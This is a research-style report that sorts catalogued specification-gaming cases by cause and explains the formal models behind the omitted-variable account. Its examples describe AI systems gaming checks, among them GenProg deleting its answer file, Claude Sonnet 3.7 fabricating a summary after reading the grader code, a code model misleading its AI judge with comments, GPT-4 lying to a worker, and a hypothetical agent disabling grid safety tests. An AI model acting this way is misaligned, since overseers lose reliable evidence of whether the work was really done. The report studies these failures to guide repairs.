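# How much specification gaming is caused by omitted variables: sorting the catalogued examples by cause

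## What specification gaming is and why its causes are counted

Specification gaming occurs when an AI system scores well on the objective its designer wrote down but fails to do what the designer wanted. Researchers have described it in evolved virtual creatures, game-playing programs, robots and language models. Reports go back to the 1980s, and some researchers have collected the cases in public lists.

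Ha (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, studied whether a learning program could improve an agent's body along with its way of moving. He used reinforcement learning, in which the program tries out behaviour, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards whatever brought more of it. Usually only the behaviour changes, but Ha also made the length and width of each leg part adjustable. In his main experiments he let each part grow or shrink by at most 75%, because a freer search can produce unrealistic designs. When he tried a looser scaling rule, the search produced an extremely tall walker that fell over and landed at the exit. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of one of the public lists, lists this case as "Long legs".

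The scoring rule makes this result unsurprising. According to *BipedalWalker v2*, the test environment's documentation page, a figure earns at least 300 points for moving forward to the far end of the course, loses 100 for falling, and loses a little for motor effort. No term in the score depends on leg length or on whether the figure walks. The penalty discourages ordinary falls, but a figure tall enough to land on the exit when it falls gets the points for the whole course. It would keep about 200 even if the simulator deducted the full 100.

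The designer wanted a better body for walking, but the objective the system received, called the proxy reward, was the points formula. Optimization, the search for bodies and movements that score higher, uses only that formula. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, writes the proxy reward as $\tilde r$ and the true objective as $r^*$, and stresses that nobody observes $r^*$ directly. For today's language models, developers build $\tilde r$ from human annotations, labels produced by other AI systems, or programs that check answers. The survey defines a reward as misspecified whenever $\tilde r$ ranks outcomes differently from $r^*$. The walker's formula meets this definition because it ranks a toppling giant above a modest walker that stumbles halfway along, while a designer who wants a walking body would presumably prefer the modest walker.

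*Specification gaming*, a DeepMind article by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), gives the usual definition of the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". When the objective is a reward, many authors call this reward hacking.

The definition depends heavily on the designer's intent. If Ha had asked for any machine that gets across the course, the giant would have been a good solution. Krakovna and colleagues accept this, writing that a loophole is a good sign for someone testing a learning algorithm, since the algorithm has found a new way to reach the objective it was given. They put gaming on a spectrum with welcome surprises such as Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in 2016 to the astonishment of Go experts, and they concede that no objective test separates the two. Anyone sorting cases by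 cause therefore has to decide first what the designer wanted, often from a sentence or two of description.

*Specification gaming examples in AI*, a post that introduced a master list of cases, reserves the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that is clearly a hack, which excludes solutions that are merely poor. The fault also has to lie in the specification. When a system learns the wrong goal from a correct specification, because that goal worked just as well in training, researchers call it goal misgeneralization and treat it as a separate problem.

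Better models still game specifications. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested language models on eight tasks that each offered a high score for an unintended action. In one, the file meant to contain an article to summarize was empty, and the automatic check tested only whether every answer was present and in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking code and then made up a summary. All the frontier models in the study gamed most of the eight tasks at least some of the time. In four pairs of open-weight models, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. Most of the models tested are from 2025, so the exact rates are out of date, but the link to reinforcement learning is a reason to expect the behaviour in their successors.

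### Russell's claim

A well-known explanation of such cases goes back to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In November 2014, Edge.org published Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), which dismissed fears of AI as a kind of mythology. Russell (2014) replied in *Of myths and moonshine* that the worry was practical. He wrote that a system optimizing an objective that depends on only some of the variables it can affect "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may strongly dislike the result. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

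An omitted variable is pushed to an extreme, rather than left at an arbitrary value, when it trades off against what the system is maximizing. In a simple example of *edge instantiation*, a system that maximizes the number of smiling faces will make each face as small as possible to fit more of them. The objective doesn't specify size, so the best-scoring solution lies at the edge of what is possible.

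Ha's measurements show the same tendency on a smaller scale. On the easier of his two walking courses, with the 75% limit in force, the widths of all four leg parts ended at 25% of the original, the lowest value he allowed. The reward had no term for width, and thin legs evidently helped the walker move. The lengths did not all shrink. Three grew to 135%, 144% and 169% of the original, while the fourth shrank to 56%, well inside the permitted range. Russell's claim therefore needs the word "often". *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* similarly qualifies the claim, which is likely to hold when the system pushes the rewarded variables themselves to unusual values, but is much less obvious when they only need to reach ordinary ones.

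Russell's observation leads easily to a stronger claim, that gaming happens because optimization drives omitted variables to extreme values. This can be called the omitted-variable account. Russell described something that happens when an objective leaves variables out, but he did not say how much of the gaming people observe comes about in this way. One can accept everything he wrote and still think that omitted variables cause little of it.

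### Four causes

The rival explanations are easiest to see next to each other. All four examples are on the list that also has the long-legged walker.

- An omitted variable is a quantity the designer cares about that does not enter the proxy reward at all. Ha's walker earned points for distance, and neither its proportions nor its gait counted.
- A measurement flaw exists when the designer does reward the intended quantity, but through a measure that can rise when the quantity does not. Human judges rated whether a simulated robot hand had grasped an object, and the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to be grasping.
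- An environment bug is behaviour of the simulator, game, data or learned world model that its builder did not intend and that the system uses. An evolved program for landing aircraft produced forces so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and registered them as zero, which gave a perfect score.
- Reward tampering means that the system changes the code, record, sensor or reference data that determine its reward. GenProg, a program that repairs other software, earned its score by matching a file of correct outputs. It deleted the file and had the repaired program output nothing.

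Other papers divide the field differently. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, tell 26 stories of surprising behaviour from across machine learning and separate systems that game a training signal from systems that break the intended constraints of their environment. They say their categories overlap somewhat. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists six kinds of reward hacking, including reward tampering and the exploitation of environment bugs. Another of the six, "objective misalignment", means systematic deviation in behaviour, which describes how the system acts but not why. Such a division may suit a detection tool, which first has to notice that something is wrong. It is less useful for deciding what to repair, which is the purpose of sorting by the four causes.

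### Each cause has its own remedy

For an omitted variable, the remedy is to add the missing term or to put a limit on the variable. Ha did both, though he added the term to save material and not to cure the toppling giant. He multiplied the reward by

$$1 + \log\left(\frac{\text{original leg area}}{\text{new leg area}}\right)$$

so that smaller legs earned more. With a natural logarithm, halving the leg area multiplies the reward by about 1.7, and doubling it multiplies the reward by about 0.3. On the easier course the walker had already slimmed down to 33% of the original leg area without this factor. With it, leg area fell to 8%. The average score, leaving out the bonus, dropped from 359 to 323, still above the 300 that counts as solving the task, although results varied far more from one trial to the next. On a harder course with obstacles and pits, leg area went from 95% of the original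 to 27%, and the score from 335 to 312. So completing the reward worked, at a modest price in performance.

Even when the cause is an omitted variable, the designer has to name the right one. Ha's formula worked for leg area, the variable it included, but it would not penalize legs ten times as long and a tenth as wide, because their area is unchanged. In these experiments, the 75% limit ruled out such shapes.

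In the other three examples, adding terms does little or nothing:

- The people judging the robot hand were already rating the right thing, whether it held the object. They needed a better view, perhaps from a second camera.
- In the aircraft simulator, a new term for the comfort of the passengers would presumably use the same force calculation, and would read zero for the same reason. Somebody has to repair the arithmetic.
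- GenProg's designers could have added more correct outputs to compare against, and the program could have deleted those too. The reference file has to sit where the program cannot change it.

Krakovna and colleagues end their article with a similar division into three open problems: capturing the human concept of a task in a reward, avoiding mistaken assumptions about the domain, and preventing reward tampering. The second problem includes environment bugs. They think simulator bugs matter outside simulators too, because the designer of a real traffic system could just as easily assume, without thinking about it, that the routing software has no security holes. The first problem covers both omitted variables and measurement flaws. It is arguably worth splitting, because a complete list of what the designer cares about would fix an omission but not a bad measure.

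The share of specification gaming caused by omitted variables matters because much of the work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, aims to find out more fully what people value and put it into the objective. If omitted variables cause most gaming, success in this work would prevent most of it. If they cause only a small part, a designer could include everything she cares about in the objective and still get failures like the robot hand, the overflow and the deleted file.

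*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* treats padded answers, flattery and tampering with the evaluator as different strategies for exploiting a single gap between $\tilde r$ and $r^*$, so one could object that the causes are not really separate. That description seems right, and it explains why all these behaviours appear under the same kind of training, but it doesn't help an engineer work out which part to fix.

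A more serious objection is that some remedies may work regardless of the cause. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that language models gamed their tasks substantially less often when the instructions let them give up on an impossible task or told them not to exploit particular features of the environment. If such a method worked completely, each cause's share of the examples would hardly matter. So far it reduces gaming without ending it, and it requires a system that can follow instructions, which an evolved landing program cannot do, so the choice of repair still depends on the cause.

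The cause of specification gaming is easiest to identify when researchers have built it in on purpose. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) sets up a small simulated cleaning task with a deliberate gap between proxy and true reward, so that the effect of a remedy on that gap can be measured exactly. In most cases on the public lists, someone trained a system, noticed odd behaviour afterwards and described it, usually in a line or two. The cause has to be inferred from that description.

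## What the omitted-variable account predicts

Russell made his claim informally. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the same situation mathematically and proves under what conditions leaving something out of an objective does harm. We can use the model to work out what specification gaming should look like if an omitted variable caused it.

### The model and its first theorem

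In the model, a human can change the world only through a robot. A state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, one for each attribute the human values. Her true utility $U(s)$ is continuous and increases with each attribute. She cannot write down all of $U$, so she gives the robot a proxy utility $\tilde U$, the model's version of the proxy reward. This proxy depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes and increases with each of them. The others are the unmentioned attributes.

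The robot can only enter states that satisfy $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is continuous and increases with every attribute. Once $C(s) = 0$, the robot can increase one attribute only by decreasing another. Each attribute $i$ also has a lower bound $b_i$. The robot moves through permitted states until the proxy is as high as these limits allow, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about its route.

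They prove (Theorem 1) that if the state converges to some final state $s^*$, then every attribute $k$ that the proxy leaves out ends at its minimum, $s^*_k = b_k$.

The proof is short. Suppose the final state left some unmentioned attribute $k$ above its minimum. The robot could then lower it by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The proxy would not change, because it does not depend on $k$, but $C$ would fall, which frees some of the budget. The robot could spend this on raising a mentioned attribute $j$ by a small amount $\delta$. The new state,

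$$s' = s^* - \varepsilon\, e_k + \delta\, e_j,$$

(where $e_k$ and $e_j$ stand for one unit of each attribute) is within the budget and has a higher proxy value than $s^*$. This contradicts the assumption that the robot had finished optimizing at $s^*$.

The proof also shows that an omitted attribute falls because it was using up something the robot could use elsewhere. Rohin Shah describes the mechanism in the same way in his comments on the paper in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, and connects the paper with Russell's reply. In the model, the extreme is always a minimum because more of every attribute is better. For a quantity the designer wants to keep small, such as the walker's leg length, flipping the sign turns the minimum into a maximum.

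### A recommendation system in numbers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designer cares about four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is their sum. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and the space in the interface. The designer includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure.

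In the paper, the system starts with high diversity and well-being. The starting point $(2, 2, 6, 6)$ and the lower bounds of zero are this report's choices, made to give definite numbers. Theorem 1 determines only the end state, so the steps leading to it are just one possible route.

| Stage | State | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 2, 6, 6) | 4 | 16 |
| Unused budget spent | (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6) | 7.5 | 19.5 |
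| Best state for the designer | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the starting utility | (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| End | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises from 4 to 14.1, while true utility starts at 16 and ends at 14.1. The optimization helps for much of the way, raising true utility to 20 before it starts to fall. True utility is back at 16 when the proxy reaches 14, so the whole net loss comes during the proxy's last one per cent increase. Over that stretch, the system gives up two units of diversity and well-being to gain 0.14 units of revenue and engagement.

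Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turn with sensitivity, the utility an attribute adds per unit of budget, $\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i} / \frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i}$. In this example it equals $1/(2s_i)$. At the start it is 0.25 for revenue and engagement but only 0.083 for diversity and well-being, so a shift towards the first two raises the designer's utility. At $(5, 5, 5, 5)$ all four sensitivities are equal, and any further shift loses more utility than it gains. A designer who watched the system could stop it there or give it a new proxy, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend intervening regularly in this way.

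Including more attributes in the proxy also raises the final true utility. With these bounds, a proxy that includes $J$ of the four attributes leads to a final true utility of $10\sqrt{J}$: 10 for one attribute, 14.1 for two, 17.3 for three and 20 for all four. With three, the human ends up better off than at the start, even though the fourth attribute has gone to zero. Theorem 1 alone therefore doesn't show that the human loses anything.

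### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 concerns how large the loss can become. Its condition is that, for every utility level $u$, the set of states that fit the budget and have utility of at least $u$ is compact. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than $u$. If the condition holds, then for any utility level and any incomplete proxy, full optimization ends at or below that level, provided that an unmentioned attribute has a low enough lower bound. If the condition fails, there is at least one proxy for which this isn't guaranteed. Diminishing returns are the typical way to meet the condition, since each attribute's sensitivity then shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

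The recommendation example can't show this well, because the square of a number grows again below zero, so pushing well-being to −5 would use up budget instead of freeing it. A better example comes from a philosophy paper, Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), which examines the conditions under which maximizing a proxy does harm. It has two attributes, say happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, with the budget $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. True utility is $x + y$ and the proxy is $x$ alone. If neither attribute can fall below zero, optimization ends at about $(4.25, 0)$, where true utility is 4.25. This is a loss for someone who started at $(3, 3)$, with a utility of 6, but a slight gain for someone who started at $(2, 2)$, with a utility of 4.

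If beauty can fall as low as −10, the optimizer ends at about $(4.32, -10)$, where true utility is −5.7. This gains only 0.07 units of happiness at a loss of ten units of beauty. With a lower bound, beauty would fall further, for ever smaller gains in happiness.

Neth has two objections to Theorem 2 as a general account of such failures. The theorem shows that the proxy would do great harm if the lower bounds were low, but they may not be, as the start at $(2, 2)$ illustrates. The condition also excludes every utility function that has a floor, although a proxy can surely do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Both objections seem right, but they matter less for sorting cases of specification gaming, because somebody has already seen that the outcome was not what the designer wanted. For sorting, we need Theorem 1, which identifies where the omitted variable should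 end up.

Neth also gives an example in which pushing an omitted variable to its minimum does no harm. The budget is $x + y \le 5$, true utility is $x + 2y$, and the proxy is $y$. Optimizing the proxy pushes $x$ to its lower bound, but so would optimizing true utility, because each unit of the budget adds twice as much utility when allocated to $y$ as when allocated to $x$. An extreme value is therefore weak evidence by itself that the reward omitted something important.

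### What the result depends on

The proof depends mostly on the trade-off, because without one an omitted variable need not change at all. Suppose that community well-being took none of the users' attention, so that only the other three attributes counted towards the limit of 100. The system would still drive diversity to zero, but it could gain nothing by lowering well-being. If well-being stayed at 6, true utility would end at 20.1.

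In the model, lowering an unmentioned attribute always frees some budget, but real trade-offs are often less simple. A leg can be too short for walking as well as too long, which is presumably why one of Ha's leg parts shrank without reaching its limit.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses a smaller example to show that an omission can be harmless. A household robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and its owner values each room equally. The paper calls a proxy hackable if there are two ways of behaving that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. A proxy that leaves out only the kitchen is not hackable. A proxy that leaves out both the kitchen and the bedroom is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. The paper's rough rule is that a proxy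 can leave things out as long as their combined value does not exceed the value of any one thing that remains.

Skalse and colleagues report that Pan and colleagues (2022) built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings, and that optimizing them led to reward hacking in five. In the other four, a known gap between the proxy and the true reward did no visible harm.

Theorem 1 also assumes that the robot optimizes fully. It describes the end state and, as Neth points out, implies nothing about how quickly a system gets there. In the table above, a system that could raise the proxy no further than 10 would have delivered the best possible result. A reward with an omission can therefore seem to work for years and begin to fail when a stronger system optimizes it.

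The proxy in the model takes the true values of revenue and engagement as its input, so it contains no measurement flaw. The function $C$ describes the world correctly, which rules out environment bugs, and the robot cannot alter $\tilde U$, which rules out reward tampering. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell were right to exclude these other causes because they wanted to study omissions. But since every failure in their model comes from an omission, we can't use it to estimate how many real failures have that cause.

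### A strict test

The same assumptions can serve as a test for individual cases. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't propose one, and the following test is a construction from Theorem 1, built here for sorting the catalogued examples. An omitted variable counts as the main cause of a case only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The rewarded quantity really rises.
2. One can name a quantity that the designer cares about and that is absent from the reward.
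3. This quantity goes to an extreme, or as far towards one as the system's limits allow.
4. A term for this quantity in the reward would remove the behaviour.

The first condition follows from assuming that the proxy is computed from the true attributes. The second is the definition of an unmentioned attribute, and the third is the theorem's conclusion. The fourth follows from the proof, because the robot lowers attribute $k$ only as long as doing so does not lower the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that every gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility if the robot has to keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting value and the mentioned attributes contribute to the proxy as they do to the human's utility. In the recommendation example, such a robot would stop at the second row of the table, with a true utility of 19.5.

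Ha's toppling walker meets all the conditions. It actually reached the end of the course, its score had no term for its proportions, its legs grew extremely long, and limiting their size prevented the result. The robot hand that hovered in front of the camera fails the first condition because it grasped nothing.

A quantity can go to a harmful extreme even when the reward includes it, so the second condition is not redundant. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show this in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They use the attribute model, but their proxy includes every attribute and increases in each, so it can be wrong only in how it trades one attribute against another. In their example, a system buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant. It has accurate data on the number of meals and on customer satisfaction, and its objective rewards both. Some objectives of this kind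 still reach their maximum when the system sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Cross and colleagues prove only that such proxies exist, and they stress that they have not shown them to be likely.

If the proxy in the recommendation example contains all four attributes but gives revenue and engagement ten times the weight of diversity and well-being, the system ends at about $(7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70)$. The true utility there is 15.5, which is below the starting value of 16. The designer has to correct the weights, and searching for a forgotten variable would not help.

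A reward can also fail because it includes an extra term. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system that can pass through a useful intermediate state on the way to its real goal. In the paper's main example, even a small reward for the intermediate state can make the system stay there for good, because it collects that reward again and again. The natural repair is to delete the term that rewards the intermediate state.

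The term added under the fourth condition has to be for the quantity named in the second. *Edge instantiation* discusses a machine that has to fill a cauldron and floods the workshop. Its designers add a rule that it may not move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it builds other machines, which flood the workshop again. The rule restricts one means of flooding, but the designers care about the amount of water on the floor. A term for that amount would count against any flood, whichever machine caused it, so the rule's failure doesn't mean that the case fails the test. The added term also only has to remove the behaviour in question. The system may well find another way to game the improved reward, but that would be a new case with its own cause.

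### Can every case be redescribed as an omission?

The main objection to the omitted-variable account is that it can fit anything. Whenever a system games its reward, there is a gap between the proxy reward $\tilde r$ and the true objective $r^*$, and one can always write

$$r^* = \tilde r + (r^* - \tilde r).$$

If the part in brackets counts as an attribute, then the designer cares about it, the proxy reward omits it, it is low when the system games the reward, and adding it would fix every case. The second, third and fourth conditions then hold automatically. Even the first can be met if one is free to redescribe what the reward was for. One could argue that the judges of the robot hand rewarded the appearance of a grasp, which did become more frequent, and that the omitted variable was contact with the object.

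People make this move with real cases, usually in a more natural form. One catalogued robot arm, rewarded for the height of a block's underside, flipped the block over instead of lifting it, and one could say that the reward left out whether the block was upright. Similarly, Skalse and colleagues call the usual line between tampering and other gaming "somewhat imprecise", because a reward function could in principle forbid all tampering if the description of the state included its effects.

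If every case can be redescribed as an omitted variable, then omitted variables explain 100% of cases, but that figure doesn't help anyone predict which behaviour will occur or choose a repair. For example, when a system has deleted the file of correct answers, its developer learns nothing from being told that the reward omitted the file's continued existence.

The reply is to restrict which variables one may name. The account has content only if the designer could have named the variable at the level at which she described the task, before anyone knew the fix. That level excludes quantities such as "real success" or "the score meaning what it should", which are not features of the task. For a walking robot, the right level is distances, legs and gaits. For a recommendation system, it is revenue and diversity, and the designers in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example know from the start that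 they are leaving diversity out.

The timing matters because patches are easy to find afterwards. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that one can typically repair a reward against any particular failure once somebody has identified it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. A variable read off from the patch therefore passes the fourth condition almost by construction, while one named in advance can fail it.

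Marklund and colleagues also illustrate the difference with an imaginary case. A coding agent maintains an energy grid's software, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests of performance and risk. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the code still passes the tests.

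The loosened thresholds are a good example of an omitted variable. Outages do fall, but the reward protects the grid's safety margin only through tests, which the agent has disabled. An engineer describing the job beforehand could easily have listed that margin among the things to preserve. The altered simulator is different because the designers did include risk in the reward, and the agent disabled the instrument that was supposed to measure it. "An unaltered simulator" could be called the omitted variable, but it describes the testing equipment, not the grid. Adding a reward term for it might help, but the more obvious repair is to keep the simulator where the agent can't write to it.

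This reply makes the account testable, but it doesn't settle every case. The most awkward problem is that designers forget things. Russell's warning was largely about quantities nobody thought to mention, and a rule that counted only what the designer wrote down would exclude them. So the rule has to count what she *could* have named. If someone had asked Ha beforehand whether he would mind a walker many times the usual height that falls over, he would presumably have said yes. But that answer is a guess, and for some cases the guess will be much less certain.

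The level of description is also partly a matter of choice. The walker's gait is an omitted variable only if the task was to find a body for walking. Neth allows the features in the model to be any aspects of the world that affect how good it is, whether or not anyone values them for their own sake, so the mathematics doesn't determine which description to use. Two careful people can apply the strict test to the same two-line summary and disagree, so anyone who reports a share of cases should show how much it changes when the doubtful cases are reclassified.

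## Choosing a catalogue and preparing its entries

Some of that disagreement disappears when the person sorting the cases has more than two lines of information about each one. Three public collections are large enough to be worth coding (assigning every case to a cause by written rules), but they differ a lot in how much detail they record.

### The collections

In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected stories from digital evolution, where a program breeds virtual creatures, circuits or other programs, often by copying the best-scoring ones with small random changes. They called for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32, the work of more than 50 researchers. The researchers behind each published story became co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand, and Lehman and his co-organizers call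 the collection fact-checked. Many of the stories describe the fitness function (evolution's equivalent of a reward), what evolved, and how the researcher stopped it. Gaming appears mainly in two of the four categories, misspecified fitness functions and exploited bugs. The other two cover solutions that went beyond what the researchers expected and solutions that resemble living things.

Dharna and colleagues set out to do the same for the rest of machine learning, and their collection appeared in August 2026. Sixteen of its 26 stories are new accounts from the researchers involved, and the other ten come from already public papers, interviews and posts. An appendix gives the origin of each story. When they called for stories, they promised contributors a chance to read the paper before it was final. They also keep an open repository for further cases.

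Much of this second collection covers topics other than gaming, such as AlphaGo's Move 37 and new experiments in quantum optics. The chapter on reward hacking has twelve stories, and not all of those fit the definition either. In one, GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. That is deception during a safety test, with no obvious score to game. Other chapters do contain gaming, such as the story of a code-writing model that added misleading comments to its programs. The AI system that judged the programs relied on the comments instead of the code.

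The third collection is the master list that Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind compiled from several shorter ones. Anyone can propose a case through an online form. The list had 30 entries in April 2018, 50 about a year later, and about 60 in 2020, when Krakovna and colleagues published their article. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy from April 2024, has 62, so the list hardly grew in those four years. Only one of the 62 has a source dated after 2019.

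Krakovna decides whether a submission fits the definition of specification gaming and often clarifies or shortens the summary. When the list had 50 entries, she estimated that she had spent about ten hours on it in total, which is too little time to check the experiments. The 2024 copy has eight columns: a title, a description, a picture or video, the authors, the original source, the person or list that supplied the example, and two columns of links. It has no column for what the designer wanted or for the reward. Only the two entries about GenProg put the evaluation metric on its own line. Besides papers, the original sources include a tweet about a Roomba, a comment on Hacker News and a bug report on GitHub.

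In spite of this, Krakovna's list is the best of the three for a count, because it is the largest and one person has held every entry to the same definition. The other two collections are more useful as evidence about particular entries. Fourteen of the list's entries are credited to Lehman and colleagues, who also describe a bug in the game Q\*bert that has its own entry. Dharna and colleagues describe six more, including the robot hand and a circuit that turned into a radio. So at least 21 of the 62 entries, about a third, have a fuller account in one of the other collections, and pooling all three would count these cases twice.

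DeepMind (2022) collects examples of goal misgeneralization in its own public spreadsheet. This fourth list has to stay separate because the specification may have been correct in those cases.

### From a summary to a record

Krakovna's list is a live spreadsheet, and new submissions change any share calculated from it, so the first step is to choose a dated version. Everyone who uses the April 2024 copy will have the same 62 entries.

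The next step is to read the original paper, or at least a longer account by someone who knows the experiment. The radio example shows why. According to its entry on the list, a genetic algorithm was supposed to configure a circuit as an oscillator, which produces a regular wave, but made a radio that picked up signals from neighbouring computers. A reader could easily conclude that the circuit took a steady wave from outside, and so gave the researchers what they wanted in an unexpected way.

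In the longer account by Dharna and colleagues, the researchers, Bird and Layzell, rewarded circuits for any measurable output, a frequency close to 25,000 cycles per second, and steadiness. The winning circuit had a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The scoring procedure sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, and some of the amplified radio signals were stable enough in that time to score well. A measurement flaw is therefore much more plausible than it seems from the summary.

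Sometimes a list entry omits how the problem was fixed. According to the list, creatures that Karl Sims bred for speed in 1994 grew very tall and fell over. Lehman and colleagues add that the creatures were scored on average ground velocity over a life of ten simulated seconds, and that the fix was to let each body settle before its motion counted. A coder working from the summary alone might have assumed that the fix was a penalty on height. That might also have worked, but only the delayed start was reported.

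Longer accounts also contain cases that the list lacks. Peter Krcah had two failures when he bred creatures to jump, and only the second is on the list. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced jumpers about 15 cm tall that rose some 7 cm off the ground, but occasionally a tall tower that scored well without moving. He then scored each creature by how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. This produced a creature with a few heavy blocks on top of a long pole. It kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot into the air, for a score nearly ten times as high.

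Two accounts of the same experiment can also disagree. In OpenAI's simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders learned to run away forever while holding something to hide behind. In the passage quoted in the list, the object is a box and this happens "in rare cases". Dharna and colleagues describe a wall, and hiders who always won. The two accounts may describe different builds of the game. The difference doesn't change the cause a coder would assign here, but she should note which account she used.

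#### What counts as one case

The entry for hide-and-seek covers four behaviours. Three exploit the physics simulation: seekers surfed on boxes, seekers launched themselves into the air off ramps, and hiders pushed ramps out of the play area. In the fourth, hiders ran away endlessly, which worked because at first neither a wall nor a penalty kept them in the play area. The entry as a whole is mostly an environment bug, but splitting it into four cases separates the three bugs from a possible omitted variable.

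Elsewhere the list splits similar cases into separate entries. Four entries titled "Reward modeling" concern the Atari games Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Pong and Private Eye. In each, researchers trained an agent on a reward model, a network that learns from human judgements what to reward, and the agent found behaviour that the model scored too highly. In Private Eye, the model rewarded actions that seemed to lead to the capture of a suspect but didn't. Three of the four entries come from the same paper. The four entries make up 6.5% of the list, but counted as a single case they would make up 1.7% (one of 59).

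Ideally, each entry would cover one behaviour under one reward. Sims's work accounts for three entries, which should stay separate because the falling creatures used ordinary physics while two other kinds exploited errors in the simulator. But splitting every entry this way requires knowing how many behaviours each experiment produced. That information is available only for the well-documented experiments, so they would get extra weight. For example, the list has a single entry for a search that was meant to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and put all the atoms at the same point. But Lehman and colleagues report that after the physicists patched their model, the search violated a different physical law.

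The list's own entries are a cruder unit, but anyone can check that there are 62. The coder should assign each compound entry the cause that fits most of its behaviours, then recount with the hide-and-seek entry split and the reward-model entries merged to see whether the result changes.

#### Goal, reward and fix

Before choosing a cause, the coder writes down the intended goal, the actual reward and the reported fix, preferably one at a time and in that order. With the goal, she also records anything else the designer would obviously have cared about. Lehman and colleagues warn their readers about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once one knows how it turned out. A coder who has already read the fix is open to the same bias when she describes the goal.

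Here are five records, based on the accounts by Lehman and colleagues and by Dharna and colleagues:

| Case | Intended goal | Actual reward | What happened | Reported fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling creatures | Move over land with limbs or like a snake | Average ground velocity over ten seconds | Tall bodies fell and somersaulted | Let the body settle before scoring |
| Pole-vaulting creatures | Jump | Greatest distance from the ground of the block that started lowest | A long pole flipped over | None given |
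| Mushrooms | Learn during one's life which objects are poisonous | Reward or punishment for eating each object | Networks ate every second object, matching the order of presentation | Randomize the order |
| Evolved radio | Steady wave at 25,000 cycles per second | Any output, right frequency, steadiness over 2 milliseconds | Circuit amplified signals from nearby computers | None given |
| Robot hand | Grasp an object | Human choices between video clips | Hand hovered between camera and object | Add visual cues for depth |

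For some entries the reward column is hard to fill. Lehman and colleagues explain that many experiments in digital evolution have no fitness function. The organisms compete for processor time or storage space, and whatever copies itself persists. The list includes a species from one such simulated world, where giving birth used no energy. Its members mostly stayed put and mated, then ate their children or mated with them to produce more food. The closest thing to a reward here is survival and reproduction, which should be recorded as an inference. Another entry has no stated objective. It describes computer-controlled characters in the video game Elite Dangerous that began crafting overpowered weapons, apparently because of a networking fault.

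### Four questions, asked in order

The coder now asks four questions about each record. The first yes determines the main cause.

1. Did the system alter the process that computes its reward? If so, the cause is reward tampering.
2. Did the system rely on behaviour of the environment that the builder did not intend? If so, the cause is an environment bug.
3. Did the quantity that the designer meant to reward fail to rise? If so, the cause is a measurement flaw.
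4. If that quantity did rise, did optimization drive an unrewarded quantity to an extreme? If so, the cause is an omitted variable.

A case with four "no" answers is unresolved. If the account doesn't give enough detail to answer a question, the coder should write "unknown", because a "no" would count as evidence against a cause that nobody has looked into.

"The system" in the first question has to mean the whole search or learning process. Lehman and colleagues report that when one of GenProg's candidate programs deleted the files of correct outputs, the other candidates, which had deleted nothing, also got perfect scores. It would be odd to assign their scores a different cause from the first candidate's.

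The third question corresponds to the first condition of the strict test, and the other conditions belong to the fourth question. Sims's falling creatures get this far. They did not touch the scoring, falling over is ordinary physics, and they really did cover ground quickly. Their height went to an extreme, and Sims's score did not include it. (This assumes that he meant to reward speed. If he meant to reward active locomotion, the third question already gets a yes.)

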